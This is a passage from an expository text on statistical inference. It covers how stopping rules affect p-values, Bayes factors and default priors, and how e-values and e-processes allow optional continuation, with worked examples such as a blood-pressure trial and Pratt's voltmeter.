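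Berger and Wolpert also argue in frequentist terms that letting the stopping rule affect an estimate makes it less accurate on average. Suppose we toss a coin to choose between making one observation and a plan that stops after one success but otherwise makes a second observation. The observed success rate is biased upwards under the second plan, so a frequentist might estimate the success probability θ as 1 after a single success under the first plan and, say, 0.8 after a single success under the second. Using 0.9 in both cases lowers the expected squared error by 0.01θ, whatever θ is. But this expectation averages over both plans, and a frequentist who has already conditioned on the coin toss may not care about it.

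### Armitage's flat prior

Armitage's warning about optional stopping applies to some Bayesians too. Suppose the observations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a Bayesian uses a *flat prior*, which treats every mean from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible. After n observations with average x̄, the Bayesian's 95% interval for the true mean is x̄ ± 1.96/√n, the same as the usual frequentist interval. An experimenter who keeps sampling until x̄ is more than two standard errors from zero is certain to stop eventually, even if the true mean is zero. In that case the final interval always excludes the true mean, but a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule still calls it a 95% interval.

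Berger and Wolpert answer that, under a flat prior, zero has no special plausibility and values near x̄ really are more credible. A Bayesian who suspects that the experimenter chose this rule because the mean might be zero can give zero some prior probability.

This changes the result considerably. Suppose the alternative is Rouder's bell curve of means. If x̄ is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor against zero is

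e^(nz²/(2(n + 1))) ÷ √(n + 1).

With 10,000 observations, a z of 3 gives a Bayes factor of 0.90, which slightly favours zero, although the two-sided p-value is 0.003. To reach a Bayes factor of 20, z must be 3.27 with 100 observations, 3.90 with 10,000 and 4.45 with a million. The experimenter is no longer certain to reach 20 by chance, because the required z grows faster than the chance fluctuations in z.

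If the null hypothesis is true, an experimenter who plans to stop when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there. Each data set at which the experimenter would stop is at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probabilities of these data sets under the alternative add up to at most 1, so under the null they add up to at most 1/20. This limit requires a *proper* prior, one whose total probability is 1. A flat prior has an infinite total, so it gives no such limit.

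Even a proper prior can yield a misleading interval when the true mean is exactly zero. If the prior is a bell curve with no extra weight on zero, the experimenter can still sample until the 95% interval excludes zero. When means are drawn from the prior, 95% of the intervals contain the true mean under any stopping rule. The prior gives the single value zero no probability, so this average stays at 95% even though the interval is certain to miss a true mean of zero.

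*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) reviews similar limits for probabilities of hypotheses. For example, a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a 5% probability and samples until that probability reaches 50% can expect to succeed at most 10% of the time. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of success is at most 5.3%, averaged over the alternatives.

### Does reliability matter after the data are in?

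Fletcher thinks these limits do not answer the main objection, because an experiment can be unreliable without being certain to mislead. In an example adapted from Steele (2013), a biologist catches fruit flies to find out whether 50% or 60% have white eyes. The biologist stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies. If 50% have white eyes, the final data favour 60% about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a biologist who always catches seven. By the stopping rule principle, the same seven flies are equally good evidence under either procedure. Fletcher argues that anyone who accepts this must deny that reliability matters to evidence even in a minimal sense.

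The 73% is how often the data mislead, not how strongly. When the biologist stops in favour of 60%, the data are never more than 1.2 times as probable under 60% as under 50%. When the data still do not favour 60% after all seven flies, they are at least 1.4 times as probable under 50%. Misleading results are therefore more common than correct ones, but weaker. Fletcher's example is a serious problem for someone who acts on any evidence, however weak, but a less serious one for someone who waits for a Bayes factor of 20.

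Both sides agree that stopping rules matter before the experiment is run. Backe (1999), in *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments*, argues that Bayesians should consider the rule when judging how well a proposed experiment would distinguish the hypotheses, and should reject some forms of optional stopping. Fletcher replies that this doesn't help a reader interpret a completed experiment.

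Bayesians also disagree about how to measure support. According to *Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024), uninformative stopping rules don't affect several common measures, including the change in a hypothesis's probability, but they can affect others. One example is Mortimer's measure, which is the probability of the data under the hypothesis minus their overall probability. With the uniform prior and even odds, the guessing hypothesis scores −0.012 if the examiner planned 12 questions and −0.003 if the examiner planned to stop at the third mistake. The scores differ because the constants 220 and 55, which would cancel in a ratio, remain when the probabilities are subtracted.

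### Priors that depend on the plan

A Bayes factor is independent of the stopping rule only if the prior is too. Many Bayesians use *default priors*, which come from a general formula and are meant for cases with little prior knowledge. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) shows that such priors often undermine the claim that stopping rules don't matter.

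One default is a rule of Jeffreys's, designed to give consistent results whichever scale one uses for θ. For the quiz, it makes the prior proportional to

√(E[N] / (θ(1 − θ))),

where E[N] is the number of questions the examiner would ask on average, given θ. If the examiner planned 12 questions, E[N] is constant and the Bayes factor against guessing is 1.08. If the examiner planned to stop at the third mistake, E[N] is 3/(1 − θ). The prior then has an infinite total, so the Bayes factor has no definite value. The estimate of θ also changes, from 0.73 to 0.76.

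Now suppose the examiner planned 12 questions but would have asked another 12 if the student had got exactly 10 right. The student got 9, so the quiz ended. The possible extra questions still raise E[N] more for some values of θ than for others, which increases the Bayes factor from 1.08 to 1.14. The change is small, but it comes from a counterfactual continuation, like the one in the withdrawn extension. A Bayesian who uses this rule, like a frequentist, has to ask what the examiner would have done if the student had scored differently.

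De Heide and Grünwald describe a similar problem in regression, where a popular default prior depends on the doses in the experiment. A researcher plans to test doses of fertiliser on 40 pots but looks at the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and it is unclear which one the researcher should use to decide whether to stop. Mayo quotes a textbook that accepts such consequences and says that objective Bayesians "have to live with some violations of the likelihood and stopping rule principles".

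A subjective Bayesian, whose prior expresses personal beliefs, avoids this problem. But de Heide and Grünwald doubt that many people who use default priors believe them. For example, under Jeffreys's prior for a fixed number of coin tosses, the coin's bias is about ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as within 0.01 of ½. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under it, and most said no.

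This matters for Rouder's result because his simulation drew the true means from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect of a fertiliser at 30 cm and analysed the data with a common default prior. The reported odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping they were much too high on average when the experiment stopped early. The odds were correct on average over the prior, but not for this particular effect, even though it was quite plausible under the prior.

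### Null hypotheses with more than one distribution

The limit of 1/20 on the probability of reaching a Bayes factor of 20 against a true null hypothesis applies when the null specifies a single distribution. If it includes several, a Bayesian averages over them, and the limit then holds only for the average probability. The probability under one of the distributions can be much higher.

Suppose the null hypothesis in the blood-pressure trial is that the drug is useless or harmful, and the alternative is that it helps. A Bayesian gives the drug's effect a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so the two hypotheses start with equal probability. In a large trial, the Bayes factor in the drug's favour reaches 20 when z is about 1.67. With one look, this happens in about 4.8% of trials of a useless drug. If the researchers keep enrolling patients until it happens, a useless drug is certain to reach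 a Bayes factor of 20, just as it is certain to reach p = 0.05. With this proper prior, the error rate averaged over all the harmful effects is still at most 1/20, but the rate is highest for a drug with exactly no effect.

Some Bayes factors avoid this problem. In Jeffreys's version of the t-test, the null hypothesis is that the mean has a specified value, and the standard deviation is unknown. Multiplying all deviations from that value by a constant leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so its error rate is the same for every standard deviation, and the limit applies to each. De Heide and Grünwald conjecture that only tests with this kind of symmetry have this property. E-values, which Chugg and colleagues propose as an alternative, must satisfy a limit for every distribution in the null hypothesis, not just on average.

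## Do e-values avoid the problem?

An *e-value* is a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values count against the null hypothesis. Write E for the e-value, and 𝔼 for the average over all the data that a given distribution could produce. The definition is then

E ≥ 0, and 𝔼[E] ≤ 1 for every distribution in the null hypothesis.

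Chugg and colleagues explain this as a bet. Before seeing the data, a statistician buys a ticket for $1 that will pay $E. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket pays at most $1 on average, however it was designed. A payout of $50 suggests either remarkable luck or a false null hypothesis. A small payout doesn't necessarily support the null hypothesis, because the statistician may have bet badly. For example, a ticket that always pays $1 satisfies the definition but provides no evidence either way.

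The definition limits how often a true null hypothesis can produce a large e-value. Suppose it produces an e-value of 20 or more with probability π. Those cases alone add at least 20π to the expected value, and the others can't add less than zero. The total is at most 1, so π is at most 1/20. The same argument works for any level α:

(1/α) × P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ 𝔼[E] ≤ 1, so P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

By Markov's inequality, a team that rejects the null hypothesis when E is at least 20 has a type I error rate of at most 5%. The inequality also makes 1/E a valid p-value, as Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2024) point out in *Safe Testing*.

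The reverse doesn't hold. If p is a sharp p-value, 1/p has an infinite expected value under the null hypothesis, so it is not an e-value. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2025), in *Authors' Reply to the Discussion of 'Safe Testing'*, explain this with lottery tickets. For each number r between 0 and 1, a fairly priced $1 ticket pays $1/r if the p-value is r or less. If the p-value is 0.10, the best ticket was the one for r = 0.10, which pays $10, but nobody knew that in advance. They therefore consider it a form of cheating to present the p-value itself as the evidence.

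When the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, any likelihood ratio against it is an e-value. Let p(x) be the probability of the data x under the null hypothesis and q(x) their probability under some alternative. The expected value of the ratio is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

Bayes factors against such a null hypothesis are e-values for the same reason.

### A second batch that may never exist

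Suppose a team calculates an e-value E₁ from a first batch of data. If someone then pays for a second batch, the team calculates E₂ from the new data alone and reports the product E₁E₂. In betting terms, the team reinvests its winnings. If nobody pays, the team reports E₁.

The second bet must also be fair given what happened in the first batch, so that 𝔼[E₂ | first batch] ≤ 1. Let c be the probability that the second batch goes ahead, given the results of the first. It can depend on those results in any way, and nobody needs to know how. The expected value of the report R, given the first batch, is

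𝔼[R | first batch] = (1 − c)E₁ + cE₁ × 𝔼[E₂ | first batch] ≤ (1 − c)E₁ + cE₁ = E₁.

Averaging over all possible first batches gives 𝔼[R] ≤ 𝔼[E₁] ≤ 1, so the report is an e-value. The unknown c cancels, so this holds whether or not the manager would have paid after a p-value of 0.07. It also holds if there is no fact about what the manager would have done, or if the manager decides by tossing a coin.

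The proof has two conditions. First, the decision to continue can't use information about the second batch's results. A manager who had seen how some of the new patients were doing could pay only when they were doing well, and E₂ would then be too large on average. Second, the team must choose how to calculate E₂ before seeing the new data. It can use the first batch to make that choice, and to set the number of new patients and the effect size it expects.

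The same reasoning covers any number of batches. An *e-process* is a running sequence of numbers E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on that gives an e-value whenever one stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only the data so far. Multiplying fair bets together, as in the proof, produces an e-process. It satisfies a stronger version of Markov's inequality, named after Jean Ville:

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t, however long the study continues) ≤ α.

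To derive this limit, we can consider a team that stops as soon as the e-process reaches 1/α, or at a deadline if it hasn't by then. The e-process's value when the team stops is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 1/α with probability at most α. This limit holds however distant the deadline is, so it also holds without one. If a drug is useless, a researcher who recalculates a p-value after every patient is certain to reach 0.05 eventually, but one who monitors an e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

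### The blood-pressure trial with e-values

To calculate an e-value for the 50-patient trial, measure the differences in standard deviations, so that their variance is 1. Take as the alternative a mean of 0.3, which corresponds to a 3 mmHg reduction in blood pressure. For n patients with test statistic z, the likelihood ratio is

E = exp(0.3√n × z − 0.045n).

If the drug does nothing, the expected value of E is 1. If the drug raises blood pressure, the expected value is below 1, so E is also an e-value for the null hypothesis that the drug either does nothing or raises blood pressure.

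Suppose that the manager does pay for 30 more patients and that they do well, with a z of 1.8:

| | First 50 patients | Next 30 patients | All 80 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction | 1.81 mmHg | 3.29 mmHg | 2.36 mmHg |
| z | 1.28 | 1.80 | 2.11 |
| One-sided p-value, as if the size were fixed | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| E-value | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The e-value for all 80 patients is the product of the two batches' e-values. With this formula, the team would get the same number by treating the 80 patients as a single batch. A dollar has become about eight, well short of the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The pooled p-value of 0.017 is below 5%, but it isn't valid if the manager would have let the team stop and announce success after a good first batch.

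If the manager withdraws the money instead, the team can report an e-value of 1.6 without asking what the manager would have done at 0.07. But 1.6 is very weak evidence, and its reciprocal, a p-value of 0.63, is far larger than the original 0.10.

These guarantees apply only if the team would have used e-values from the start. Suppose instead that the researchers would have announced success if p₁ were 0.05 or less, and that they switch to e-values only when they extend the trial because p₁ is between 0.05 and 0.20. They would then declare a useless drug successful in about 5.1% of trials. The excess over 5% is small because an e-value rarely reaches 20 by luck. With e-values, a reader still needs to know what the team would have reported, though not when it would have continued.

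### The cost in power

Even if the team had planned from the start to enrol 80 patients, so that the p-value of 0.017 was valid, the e-value would still be 7.9. Requiring E to reach 20 is stricter because it allows for any later looks the team might take. At 50 patients, E reaches 20 only if z is at least 2.47, which happens in 0.7% of trials of a useless drug. The rest of the permitted 5% covers looks that may never happen.

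If the drug really lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, the ordinary test at 50 patients detects the effect 68% of the time, while the e-value reaches 20 only 36% of the time. But a team that narrowly misses can continue. After the first-batch e-value of 1.6, the next 30 patients would need an average reduction of at least 4.3 mmHg to bring the product to 20, which has a 24% chance of happening if the true effect is 3 mmHg. The pooled p-value would reach 0.05 with an average reduction of only 1.88 mmHg, which has a 73% chance under the same assumption.

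Grünwald and colleagues compare the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. They estimate that, with a single test at a fixed sample size, this kind of e-value needs about 2.2 times as many observations as the ordinary test at the 5% level and 1.7 times as many at the 1% level. Solving directly for 80% power gives 1.9 and 1.6. The e-value compares better if researchers check it after every observation and stop once it reaches 20. For small effects, they must then plan for up to 39% more observations than the ordinary test needs, but they use about 20% fewer on average if the effect is real.

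For an effect of 3 mmHg, the numbers of patients are roughly:

| Method | Most patients needed | Average if the drug works as hoped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, fixed size | 69 | 69 |
| E-value, fixed size | 131 | 131 |
| E-value, checked after every patient | 100 | 58 |

Grünwald and colleagues tentatively conclude that if all researchers switched to e-values, science might need about the same amount of data as now, or slightly less, provided that the share of studies with a real effect is "not too small". Their own figures imply that e-values would reduce the average amount of data only if at least about two thirds of studies had a real effect, because nearly every study without one continues to its maximum size. Researchers could use less data by abandoning hopeless studies early. E-values allow this without raising the type I error rate, but it would reduce power somewhat.

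They also describe a "Tragedy of the Commons", in which everyone may benefit from results that others can safely build on, but each team has to fund a larger maximum sample. They consider this one of the biggest obstacles to the use of e-values. The comparison with a fixed-size test also favours e-values, because planned interim looks reduce the average size of ordinary trials too. Ryan Martin, who seconded the vote of thanks at the 2024 meeting, noted that researchers can adjust classical methods to allow for a restricted set of stopping times. Grünwald and colleagues agree that such methods have more power than e-processes, which allow for every stopping time, but reply that these adjustments deal with stopping within a study and not with continuing from one study to the next.

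Another discussant, Sander Greenland, challenged Grünwald and colleagues to find a powerful e-value for a common two-sided test whose statistic is the square of a z. Greenland had tried two deliberately naive choices, and the better one reached 20 only at a p-value of 0.0000077. In their reply, they first propose an e-value that spreads its bets over a wide range of effect sizes. It is only 1.8 at a p-value of 0.05 and reaches 20 at 0.0007. A bet on a single effect size, chosen to give the most power at the 5% level, reaches 20 at about 0.007. No other likelihood ratio in this test reaches 20 at a larger p-value, so even the best one needs a p-value well below 0.05.

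Glenn Shafer thought they had conceded too much by saying that e-values need more data. In his view, one should first convert the p-value into an honest bet. One way is the formula 1/√p − 1, which turns any valid p-value into an e-value. This e-value reaches 20 only when p is at most 0.0023, so it is a stricter measure than the likelihood ratio for the blood-pressure trial, which reaches 20 at p = 0.0067. They agree with Shafer about measuring evidence, but say that their remark was about tests that only accept or reject. A drug company that needs the regulator to accept its drug therefore still needs the extra data.

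### Multiplying is safe, recalculating may not be

E-values calculated separately for 50 patients, 80 patients and so on, each with the best formula for that sample size, need not form an e-process. If a team has 80 patients instead of 50, calculating a new e-value for all 80 from scratch generally gives a different number from multiplying. Recalculating is harmless for the likelihood ratio in the blood-pressure trial, because both methods give the same number.

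One can turn any ordinary 5% test into an extreme e-value that equals 20 if p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise. If p is sharp, its expected value is 20 × 0.05 = 1 at any fixed sample size. Suppose the manager extends the trial whenever the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, and the team then recalculates the result from the pooled p-value. The error rate is then 7.0%, as before, so the expected value is 20 × 0.070 = 1.4, which exceeds the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value.

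The withdrawn extension causes the same problem for e-values. With its error rate of 5.7%, the expected value is 20 × 0.057 = 1.14, which exceeds the limit of 1 for a valid e-value. A counterfactual continuation can therefore invalidate an e-value as well as a p-value, if the team would have recalculated it. The team can avoid this by multiplying the e-values from each batch instead, but this crude e-value was zero after the first batch, so the product would also be zero.

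More sensible e-values can have the same weakness. With a single alternative and several distributions in the null hypothesis, the *numeraire* is the e-value with the highest expected logarithm under the alternative. Chugg and colleagues note that the numeraires for successive sample sizes do not generally form an e-process. *Universal inference*, which divides by the likelihood of the null distribution that best fits the data, does give an e-process. But in this setting the numeraire is at least as large as the universal inference e-value for every possible data set, so researchers who use universal inference accept weaker evidence in exchange for the freedom to stop at any time.

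Grünwald and colleagues give an example in which the size of each batch matters. A trial compares success rates in two groups, and the null hypothesis is that the rates are equal but unknown. If the researchers compute the best e-value for each patient separately and multiply the results, every factor is 1 and the evidence never grows, because one patient's result can always fit some common rate. If they take patients in pairs, one from each group, the evidence can grow, and they can stop after any complete pair.

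The freedom to continue for any reason sometimes has a technical limit. The e-process for Jeffreys's t-test uses only the size of each observation relative to the first, and its guarantee covers stopping rules based on those relative sizes. If researchers stop based on the raw measurements and then multiply results from several studies, the product can have an expected value above 1. Grünwald and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because the most obvious rule, stopping when the e-value is large enough, is allowed.

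### Pratt's voltmeter

The counterfactuals so far have concerned how much data researchers would have collected. John Pratt described a different kind in 1962, in the published discussion of Birnbaum's theorem. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes with an accurate meter. In Chugg and colleagues' version, a statistician calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the mean is 7 volts, assuming a normal distribution with a known spread. The statistician then visits the laboratory and notices that the meter reads only up to 10 volts. None of the readings reached 10, but the meter would have cut off any voltage above that, so the statistician says the p-value needs to be recalculated.

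The engineer says she has another meter with a higher range, which she would have used if any reading had reached 10. The statistician is relieved, because the original p-value was right after all. The next day, the engineer calls to say that the high-range meter was not working on the day of the experiment. The statistician tells her that a new analysis is needed. The astounded engineer asks if her oscilloscope will matter next, and objects that she learned exactly what she would have learned with a working meter.

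A broken high-range meter can make a result significant at the 5% level even if nobody used that meter. Suppose two tubes both read 9.2 volts, the standard deviation is 2 volts, and the statistician uses the average recorded reading as the test statistic. The one-sided p-value is 0.060 if the high-range meter works and 0.039 if it doesn't. The p-value is smaller with the broken meter because some pairs of tubes no longer count as more extreme than the observed result. For example, tubes of 12 and 7 volts average 9.5, which is more extreme than 9.2, but a meter that stops at 10 would record them as 10 and 7, which average only 8.5.

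E-values don't automatically avoid the problem. A statistician who bets on the ordinary test, with a payout of $20 for p ≤ 0.05 and nothing otherwise, must report an e-value of 0 if the high-range meter was working and 20 if it was broken. This bet is extreme, but better ones can also depend on the meter. When the null hypothesis contains several distributions, the best e-value is usually a Bayes factor with a prior on the null hypothesis that keeps the e-value's expectation at or below 1 under every null distribution. Calculating that expectation involves averaging over all the readings the equipment could have produced, so a different limit on the meter can lead to a different prior and e-value.

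A likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses avoids the problem. Two readings of 9.2 are 3.3 times as probable if the mean is 9 volts as if it is 7, whichever meters were working. The ratio also keeps its guarantee, since its expected value under the null hypothesis is 1 with either meter. That expected value is the sum of the probabilities of all possible records under the alternative, which is 1 however the equipment sorts voltages into records.

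Chugg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing an event from the random variable that produced it. The event the engineer observed was that both tubes measured 9.2 volts. A *random variable* is a rule that assigns a record to every possible state of the world, including those in which a tube is at 12 volts. The rule with a working high-range meter records 12 volts as 12, while the rule without one records it as 10. Both rules give the same record for the voltages that occurred, so no one can tell from the data which rule was in force.

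Calculating a likelihood ratio between two specified hypotheses requires only the probability of the observed event under each, while calculating a p-value also requires knowing how the rule would have recorded every other possible outcome. Most e-values require this too, because 𝔼[E] is an average over every possible record.

The distinction also applies to their earlier example of five observations with an unknown stopping rule. An e-process can handle this case because the stopping rule determines only where in the sequence the researcher stops, so the value after five observations is the same under any rule. The broken voltmeter, by contrast, could have changed the observations themselves, and an e-process assumes a known rule for recording each one. It is an open question whether statisticians can define e-processes for events alone, except in the case of two fully specified hypotheses.

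Grünwald thinks such an extension may be possible because the two kinds of story have a similar structure. In both, researchers first get limited information, such as data from 50 patients or a reading at the top of the scale, and then decide whether to get more. The difficulty is combining in one formula quantities whose definitions are known and quantities whose definitions are not. He suggests this may require tools from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, rather than from probability or statistics.

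### Choosing the bet

Even for the simplest problems there are many e-values, and two analysts with the same data can report very different ones. For the extended blood-pressure trial, here are five choices that the team could have made in advance:

| Bet | First 50 patients | Next 30 patients | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for an effect of 2 mmHg | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Likelihood ratio for an effect of 3 mmHg | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
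| Likelihood ratio for an effect of 5 mmHg | 0.18 | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| 1/√p − 1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| 20 if p ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

All five are valid. A team that expected an effect of 5 mmHg has lost 42% of its dollar on data that another team might consider promising. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that p-values depend on the choice of test statistic and Bayes factors on the choice of prior. They concede that the choice is somewhat clearer for p-values, because frequentists broadly agree that the best test is the one with the most power.

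Grünwald and colleagues recommend the e-value with the highest expected logarithm under the alternative. They use the logarithm because winnings multiply from one batch to the next. A gambler who maximised the expected payout would put everything on the most favourable outcomes and usually go bankrupt. At the 2024 meeting, Ruodu Wang objected that it is unclear what the expected logarithm means for a single e-value, and gave examples where it is minus infinity although the e-value will probably be large. Grünwald and colleagues admit in their reply that this is a "sore point", since they apply the criterion to individual e-values but justify it by what happens over many batches.

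The choice of bet also brings back a counterfactual about the analyst. If a team waits for the results of all 80 patients and then picks the effect size with the largest likelihood ratio, it picks 2.4 mmHg and gets a ratio of 9.3. That ratio is not an e-value, because ratios chosen this way have an infinite expected value when the drug does nothing. A reader who sees the ratio therefore needs to know whether the team would have used 2.4 mmHg with different data. Greenland warned of such "e-hacking", and Grünwald and colleagues share the concern. A protocol can address it by specifying the formula in advance, which is easier than predicting every decision a manager might make.

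Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, doubt that the betting interpretation helps and call it vague. As Bayesians, they also object that only the first e-value in a series is a coherent Bayes factor. A Bayesian would update the prior after each batch of data, and the product of the e-values would then be the Bayes factor for all the data. Grünwald and colleagues allow this but don't require it. If a second research group uses its own prior instead, the product keeps its error guarantee but may no longer express any one person's change of opinion.

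Samuel Pawel and Leonhard Held questioned whether "safe" tests would make science more reliable. They pointed out that researchers may still prefer fixed designs, partly because looking at a clinical trial's interim results means unblinding them, which can threaten the trial's integrity. Grünwald and colleagues replied that their main concern was combining separate studies, which doesn't require anyone to look at a trial before it ends. They accepted that "safe" may not have been a good name, since no method can be safe in every sense.
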